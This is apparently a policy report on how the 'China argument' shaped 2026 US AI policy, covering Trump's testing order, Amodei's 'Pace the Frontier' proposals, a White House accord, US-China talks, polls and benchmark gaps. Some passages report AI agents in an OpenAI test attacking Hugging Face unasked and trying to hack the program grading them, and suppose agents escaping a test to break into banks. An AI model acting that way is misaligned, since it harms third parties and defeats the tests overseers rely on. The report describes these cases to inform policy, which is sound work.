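The China argument can rarely be traced this clearly. Newsom did not mention China when he vetoed SB 1047, but here an adviser made the argument in private and the president repeated it in public a few hours later. However, the account of the call comes from anonymous officials, some of whom were angry with Sacks, and people involved also gave other reasons for the delay. One told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Four told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not come on short notice.

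Sacks's two points are hard to reconcile. If companies were already letting the government test their models, and America was ahead, testing had not ended America's lead. The order could have done serious harm only if it made the tests much longer. That was a reasonable worry about 90 days, and according to Politico, industry officials had asked for 14. The government might also have lacked the staff to examine every model in time. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models.

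But a company that shared its model for 90 days would have lost sales first to American competitors that declined to share theirs. A binding rule for every American developer would remove this weakness of a voluntary system. Sacks feared that the voluntary system would eventually become such a rule, and he had some reason to, because the drafters' promise against licensing could not stop Congress from requiring licenses later.

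### What changed by June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, without a ceremony. An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences between the signed order and the draft, both in the section on developers.

| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
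| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of its standards agency, NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who decides which models count | The NSA | The NSA |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorized | Not authorized |

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the system voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. The system was already voluntary in the draft, so he kept that part from being changed. Sean Cooksey of BGR, Vance's former lawyer, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) also concludes that the core of the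 draft survived.

The government may get a model more than a month before the public does. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) counts the 30 days back from the day a developer plans to give the model to its trusted partners, although news reports described them as a month before public release. If a company planned to give a model to banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, two months before the public. However, the tests that decide which models qualify cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify.

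Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. A Cato Institute analyst called it a step in the right direction but worried that the NSA's director could use his discretion against companies in conflict with the government, such as Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

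The China argument therefore probably got the industry a 12-day delay and a review period 60 days shorter. It did not persuade Trump that early testing was incompatible with staying ahead of China. He also faced pressure from the other side. Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and days before the canceled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

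### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In July a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. On July 28 AI industry employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the phrase in a September 12 essay that linked to the letter.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI, he writes, has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents also tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

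He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens and try to prevent it. He thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in this order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
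2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei says parts of the second step would be "legally challenging" without the government's help, probably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. He also says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

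The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, and that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Musk was among those who had spoken with Trump just before Trump postponed the testing order, though Axios did not report what Musk said.

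Besides their fears, these men had business reasons to want a slowdown. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for marketing. If every company slowed down by the same amount, the leaders would keep their lead, and he places Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of the rest. But the evaluators would be useful whatever the companies' motives, because they could tell outsiders whether a company had really slowed down.

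### How Amodei uses China

Amodei accepts much of the China argument. He writes that America and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, and he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Anthropic had earlier published a similar argument, warning that Washington could squander its advantage in computing power and give China's Communist Party a chance to catch up.

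He disagrees with Trump about what to do with the lead. He first wants to enlarge it by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on smuggling and stopping unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's. He believes this could widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a Global Times article carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. American companies could then use part of the lead to make their models safe.

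That would let America slow down without China's agreement and still be ahead. But he accepts that companies in democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead allows, as Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*.

A public dispute over distillation had begun a few days earlier, when the FBI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused America of seeking a monopoly. Amodei's company would gain directly from a crackdown, because Claude is one of the models being copied.

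The hardest objection is that China may keep going. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). His answer postpones the dilemma but doesn't remove it. If the chip controls work, America can slow down for a few years without being overtaken. If they fail, or if the safety work outlasts the lead, American companies have to speed up again or accept that China will pass them. He therefore needs the third step, although he regards it as uncertain.

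In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), the education writer Stefan Bauschard agrees that America cannot stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

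Those questions apply at least as much to Trump's position. If a lead turned out to matter little, Amodei's plan would still have some value because its safety work would reduce the risk of an accident. A policy of speeding up for the sake of the lead would have much less value in that case.

### The replies in Washington

Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He said "whoever wins AI wins". At the United Nations the following week, he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Leavy agreed with him about the importance of winning in UnHerd's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

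Trump's slogan fits a race in which the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. If the two countries keep overtaking each other with better models for decades, nobody wins in that sense, and a delay of a few months means losing some sales and influence. Trump did not say which kind of race he meant.

Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an article by a scholar of international relations and technology, argues that if America slowed down, China would too, because Chinese developers learn from American models. It borrows an image from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which America is a speedboat pulling China on water-skis. Amodei's crackdown on distillation would cut that connection. This would hurt Chinese developers at first, but an American slowdown would then affect them less, so the two ideas partly conflict.

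House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed, though other people wanted one and Johnson may have been answering them. Johnson also claimed that AI companies could regulate themselves, but Amodei, who headed one of them, thought they could not do it entirely alone. He wanted the government to require other companies to admit evaluators, and he said that some agreements between companies would need government support.

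Bessent, who wanted AI companies to be accountable as well as ahead of China, was much closer to Amodei's position. In principle, he could support evaluators, tests and chip controls and still refuse to limit the pace of AI development.

Trump was less strict with China on chips than Amodei was. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* observes that both men wanted to keep China from catching up, but Trump was willing to sell it H200 chips and had not punished Chinese companies for distillation. One reason was that Beijing could restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American companies need for missiles and drones. Trump had warned that a slowdown could let China overtake America, yet he was allowing sales that Amodei thought would help China catch up. The November rule on shipments to Southeast Asia later moved Trump's policy somewhat closer to Amodei's.

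### The replies from China

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

The experts the newspaper interviewed went further and grouped Amodei with his American opponents. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that US officials wanted to preserve American dominance and that technology companies talked of slowing down to keep competitors from catching up. He predicted that no company would actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought Americans assumed that other countries would treat the United States the way it would treat them.

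The charge of containment is partly right. Amodei says openly that he wants to slow China's progress, and Johnson and Bessent both want America to stay ahead. But the charge omits the difference that matters most for safety, which is that American companies would also accept limits under Amodei's plan, with inspectors checking that they complied, while Johnson would leave them free of such limits. A Chinese official worried about an AI accident in California would have good reason to prefer Amodei's plan, even if they disliked its chip controls.

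Xiang Ligang, a telecom commentator, raised a better objection, that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by saying a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while proposing to hold China back. In a letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser similarly argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat.

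The tension Xiang describes makes an agreement on AI harder to reach but does not rule one out, because rivals can negotiate while they compete. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, each for its own reasons, to limit nuclear missiles, while Washington and its allies still restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc.

### The White House accord

On September 29 the White House published an executive order on AI, which Trump calls "super intelligence", and a voluntary accord with the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, signed the accord. Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News,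 *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

The accord had few dates until December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House said they had agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for these controls. By that date, the companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

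These commitments respond to the kind of failure that happened at Hugging Face. They resemble Amodei's first step, though an auditor hired by a company may see less than an evaluator with an employee's access. They do not limit how fast anyone builds more capable models. Within weeks of denouncing the slowdown, Trump had accepted some outside checks, as long as companies agreed to them voluntarily. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this in May, writing that voluntary measures were the "ceiling" of this administration's policy on frontier AI.

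In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on both the overall pace of AI development and AI's ability to improve itself without people. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He still considers a full stop undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and still wants the chip controls.

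### The dialogue with China

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House on September 24. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the talks candid and constructive in a report that China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American and Chinese officials had held a first dialogue on AI in 2024.

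An incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose AI agents escape from a test at a Chinese company and start breaking into American banks. American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese government and retaliate. If Chinese officials can call at once, explain what happened and help stop the agents, both countries are safer, and neither gives up any progress in AI. That probably made the channel easy for Trump to accept while he was rejecting a slowdown.

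In a speech reported on November 11, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Yet in May, Trump had postponed an order on such testing because it might endanger America's lead over China.

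Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on an exception for fully autonomous weapons. The Shenzhen statement is closer to Anthropic's view, but Bessent did not say what counts as a major action or how either side would check the other.

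It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent spoke of the dialogue as established, and the two presidents discussed AI in person, but neither Sputnik's report of his speech nor Rediff's account of the summit describes a session of the dialogue. The talks also have not shown whether China would slow down if America did. Trump had ruled out a slowdown before the talks began, so he had no reason to ask Xi for one.

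## Who makes the argument, and whom it persuades

Reporters learned of some uses of the China argument, such as David Sacks's call to Trump, almost by luck. To get a wider view, researchers have searched newspapers, Senate hearings and companies' lobbying papers. Pollsters have asked voters whether the argument convinces them, and most voters say they would still rather have rules.

### Press coverage

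For *Mainframes* (2020), CSET, the Georgetown think tank, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs had published from 2012 to 2019. The researchers looked for passages that described AI as a contest, such as an "arms race", a "Sputnik moment" or a "battle for talent". They then sorted the passages by purpose:

- Explaining, as when a reporter writes that American and Chinese companies want to hire the same engineers.
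- Motivating, as when a senator says that Congress must therefore double the research budget.
- Criticizing, as when a scholar writes that talk of a race is misleading.

People most often brought up competition to explain, though they increasingly used it to motivate or criticize. Only the motivating use comes close to the China argument. Those who most often used competition this way came from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad. As a share of all AI coverage, talk of competition peaked in 2015, two years before China published the plan that alarmed Washington.

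*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the search on a much larger scale, with 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, a computer counted 1,702, or about 1.4 percent, as describing a competition because "AI" appeared within 20 characters of words like "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". But the largest single source was PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases. A release that promised retailers "a strategic advantage with AI" could count as talk of competition without mentioning China.

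Both studies end before ChatGPT's release and the lobbying over SB 1047, so they provide little evidence of how common the argument is now. Even a perfect count could not show whether speakers believed what they said or changed anyone's mind. Historians learned that DARPA's Robert Cooper doubted the Japanese threat by comparing his public case with his private views. To show influence, a researcher has to trace a particular decision, as reporters did with Trump's testing order.

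### The Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and groups their statements by theme. Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI companies serve the country's values and interests. Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

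William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators to balance concerns about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs the AI company DeepMedia, agreed that "something needs to be done" but warned the senators not to copy China's "state-driven" regulation. His warning is hard to reconcile with the usual China argument, because an American safety rule is less likely to give Chinese companies an advantage if China regulates AI as heavily as he suggests.

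Leach argues that executives supplied these beliefs and senators took them up, but her evidence is weak on China. Her main example of a senator is Chris Coons, a Democrat, who worried about AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party. But Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Leach also gives representative examples rather than counts, so readers cannot tell how often anyone brought up China. She describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her own list puts only eight of the 21 in that category alone. The rest included academics, news publishers and former employees of AI companies. Her study is good evidence that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but not that the senators learned to do so from the executives.

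### *When the Chips are Down*

The most detailed history of the argument is *When the Chips are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu's article in Transformer is largely based on it. The paper traces the argument from 2017 to 2025 through advertisements, industry papers and congressional testimony. It finds that people used the argument first to support military budgets and oppose regulation, then to support export controls, and under Trump to support looser rules and wider sales of American technology. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 advice to the White House. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation.

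The article also shows that some of the people who make the argument have close ties to the officials who set policy. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's technology advisers, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Vance had worked for a firm owned by the investor Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Such connections get people a hearing but don't always get them the policy they want. Three months after the inauguration, for example, the administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

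A history like this depends on the cases it includes. Liu's article covers many uses of the argument but leaves out its worst defeat, the Senate's 99-to-1 vote against the moratorium on state laws.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh has also claimed that the idea of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that in October 2018 Xi Jinping told China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Xi's order shows that Americans did not invent the whole rivalry, but it is consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, because a country can want the best AI industry without trying to build superintelligence.

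The critics disclose ties of their own. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Hashim edits Transformer, so the article is not independent confirmation of the paper. People who share the foundation's worry about AI catastrophes also have a reason to dislike an argument against safety rules. Still, Liu names the foundation among those who shaped Biden's China policy, a detail that a writer who only wanted to please it would probably have left out.

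The argument may also have persuaded some people in China, though not in the way its supporters intended. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan, which begins by saying that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The remark is a good description of the security dilemma, though it comes from only one person.

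### Race and the "yellow peril"

Kerry McInerney, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in her 2024 article *Yellow Techno-Peril* that talk of an AI arms race draws on racial stereotypes of China. The "yellow peril" was a 19th-century fear that East Asian peoples would overwhelm Western civilization, and she thinks it has returned as a fear that they will do so with technology.

The Japanese scare gives her argument some support. Feigenbaum and McCorduck opened their warning about Japanese computers with Sun Tzu, a Chinese general from about 2,500 years ago. The stereotype can also hurt people. In 2018 the Justice Department began a "China Initiative" against economic spying, and ended it in 2022 after complaints that the program cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin.

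But Americans also spoke of races and gaps with the Soviet Union, whose leaders were mostly white, and people can fear a nuclear-armed rival without being racist. Many warnings about China also concern things that people can check, such as how many chips a Chinese factory makes or what the Communist Party censors, and a prejudiced speaker may get these right. McInerney's criticism matters most when speakers cite national character instead of evidence, for example by saying that China will never slow down because the Chinese think in centuries. If they instead pointed to a particular agreement that Beijing had broken, others could test their argument.

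### What voters say about rules

When pollsters ask only about regulation, most Americans want more of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent thought it had done too much. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries on how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation" and found agreement highest in China, Britain and the United States. This result counts against the idea that only Westerners want limits on AI, though Beijing does not have to follow Chinese public opinion.

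These questions don't mention any drawback to rules. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 80 percent said yes, including 79 percent of Republicans. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to continue his commission's work. The think tank has long urged America to stay ahead of China, so it had no obvious reason to want this answer.

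Other pollsters mentioned China in their questions. Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to managing AI's risks and rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China" (Balara, 2025). Eight in ten chose the careful approach. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters. A majority wanted stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans favored the rules than opposed them.

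A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group founded by former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, comes closest to testing the argument directly. The group asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33 percent, but half still preferred limits.

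| Poll | Cost of rules that the question mentions | For rules or caution | For speed or fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | None | 65% | 8% |
| Gallup | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Balara | Less chance of staying ahead of China | About 80% | About 20% |
| America's New Majority Project | China might lead the world in AI | 50% | 33% |

Gallup let people say they were unsure, and 11 percent did. Among those who took a side, about one in ten wanted speed, compared with two in ten in the Fox News poll. The two polls differ in other ways, but along with the 14-point shift they suggest that mentioning China persuades perhaps one voter in ten, which is too few to change the majority view.

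Some of the shift may come from people guessing what the pollster expects when they hear a warning and then get the same question again. A better experiment would ask a random half of the sample about the rules alone, and ask the other half the same question after telling them the rules might help China. The difference between the halves would measure the effect of mentioning China.

An older experiment came close to this. For GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 2,000 Americans all read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, which the researchers assigned at random:

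- One article said that America must invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a national security official. It barely changed people's views.
- Another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. It cut agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27 percent.
- The last gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. It had little effect.

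Musk's warning may have worked because of who he was, or the result may have been partly chance, since Hawking's warning did not work. The experiment could not measure the effect of mentioning China, because all the participants had already read about China, and it asked about military spending and cooperation rather than safety rules. Whether participants wanted more military AI was almost unrelated to whether they wanted to cooperate with China, which shows that people do not always see a choice between the two where politicians do.

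In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought America was. Many people therefore already believe something more alarming than Vance and Trump's claim that America leads. Large majorities want rules anyway, so most voters reject the argument for some reason other than thinking China is far behind.

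Supporters of the China argument can fairly answer that "rules" and "a careful approach" sound good to almost anyone. A voter who likes caution in general might oppose a particular law after hearing that it would delay new medicines or close a local company. Voters could also be wrong about how much harm a slower pace would do, and polls can't show whether they are.

### Why officials listen anyway

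The argument can move Republican officials without winning over their voters. In Pew Research Center's survey, 54 percent of Republicans said it was extremely or very important for America to lead the world in AI, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. But *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that majorities in both parties support mandatory safety standards. Only 20 percent of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI. A Republican politician who wants to override state laws therefore does better to talk about beating China, because more of his voters care about that than support preemption.

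The AI Policy Institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its questions may favor them, but Gallup's result among Republicans points the same way.

Republican politicians and activists are divided as well. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a split between investors such as Sacks, who want to remove rules, and Steve Bannon's allies, who want the government to approve powerful models before release. Many conservative Christians distrust AI as a kind of false god, and parents worry about their children's mental health. The White House was divided too. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested reviewing AI models much as the government reviews drugs, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

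In May 2026, however, Trump alone decided whether to sign the testing order. Bannon's side had written him an open letter, but Sacks could call him directly. The day after Trump postponed the order, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI's dangers, published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. But few of those voters were likely to choose a president based on AI testing.

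Voters have more influence when politicians have to take sides in public. Republican senators had to do so on the moratorium, and all but one voted to remove it.

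## How close China is, and what it is trying to build

In June 2026, 36 percent of Americans told Pew that China was ahead in AI. On July 16 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3. It beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages in tests by the rating site Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But when British and American government testers told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release.

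Both results can be right, because a model can be excellent at web design and mediocre at hacking. People who call China close or far behind often rely on one such measure. Being close also doesn't show that China is trying to take the lead, since a country can stay close by following the leader cheaply, with no plan to pass it.

### The 2.7 percent gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, which shows people two answers to their question, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. A 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100.

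The percentage means very little because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent without any change in people's preferences.

Votes also depend on what people ask. If someone asks for a birthday poem or an email summary, both models will do it well, and the person will choose based on taste. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can raise their ratings by adapting models to Arena without making them more capable in general.

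On this measure, the gap had grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was 5 points, or 0.4 percent, behind. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record. If the newspaper was using Arena's ratings, that claim was wrong, because the gap had been smaller in February 2025.

### Months behind

Other researchers give models tasks that have right answers, then check how much earlier the best American models did as well as the Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that led the index in those years was American.

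In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek's new V4 Pro. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind.

CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, and kept some of them secret so that developers could not train their models on the questions. These precautions made a large difference. V4 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, both scored 96 percent on a set of contest mathematics problems, but on a secret test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. When many models get nearly everything right on a test, as they did on the mathematics problems, the test is no longer useful for comparing them.

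Across all its tests, CAISI put GPT-5.5 460 points ahead of V4, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If V4 had a one-in-five chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have nearly a four-in-five chance. That is a much bigger gap than Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent suggests.

CAISI and DeepSeek agree that America leads, and their estimates of the gap differ by a few months. DeepSeek acknowledged in its own technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. That admission supports CAISI's finding, which might otherwise be doubted because CAISI belongs to an administration that likes to say America is ahead.

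The shortest estimate of the gap compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. This figure leaves out closed Chinese models, such as some of Alibaba's, and would include an open American model, but people often treat it as China's lag because most leading Chinese models are open. It may also be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half.

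Britain's AI Security Institute measured only hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu, were four to seven months behind the frontier. Open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the seven-month figure comes from long attacks on simulated networks, which require a model to plan and carry out many steps. The institute warns against inferring anything about other abilities from these results.

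| Source | What it compares | Gap | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | People's votes on the best American and Chinese models | 2.7 percent | Hard tasks that few users ask for |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | The best American and Chinese models on many tests | 7 months on average | Everything released in 2026 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on nine tests | 8 months | Other new Chinese models |
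| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models on many tests | 4 months on average | Closed Chinese models |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models and American ones at hacking | 4–7 months | Every ability except hacking |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a gap in the same range. It found the model about level with one that OpenAI had released six months earlier, while Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, had compared the model's coding ability with that of much newer American models.

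The gap may have grown since the summer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind at hacking. In late November, the best American model scored 65 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. Part of that difference comes from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method that slightly hurt Chinese models. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months as Washington stops Chinese companies from renting chips abroad and American companies make their models harder to copy.

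None of these tests covers unreleased models or Chinese military systems.

China is therefore close enough for its position to matter, and the second premise of the China argument is at least half right. The claim that China is rapidly catching up has weaker support. China was about seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025, and most estimates since then put the gap at four to eight months.

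### Sixteen times the computing power

The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Its half-year lead in AI seems oddly small given that advantage.

The main reason is that, as ChinaTalk explains, each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. Suppose each step takes four times as much. A country with 16 times the computing power is then two steps ahead, because four times four is 16, but it isn't 16 times as capable.

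Epoch AI's estimates for particular models show the same pattern:

| Model | Country | Computing operations used in training | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |
| Grok 4 | United States | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |

GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computing power to train as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored five points higher. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took nearly 120 times as much and scored only two points higher. Epoch AI labels both American computing figures "speculative", but even if they are several times too high, they suggest that a company gains surprisingly little from extra computing power if it uses it badly. The two American models were also older than the Chinese one, so Moonshot's engineers could use methods that didn't exist when xAI and OpenAI trained theirs.

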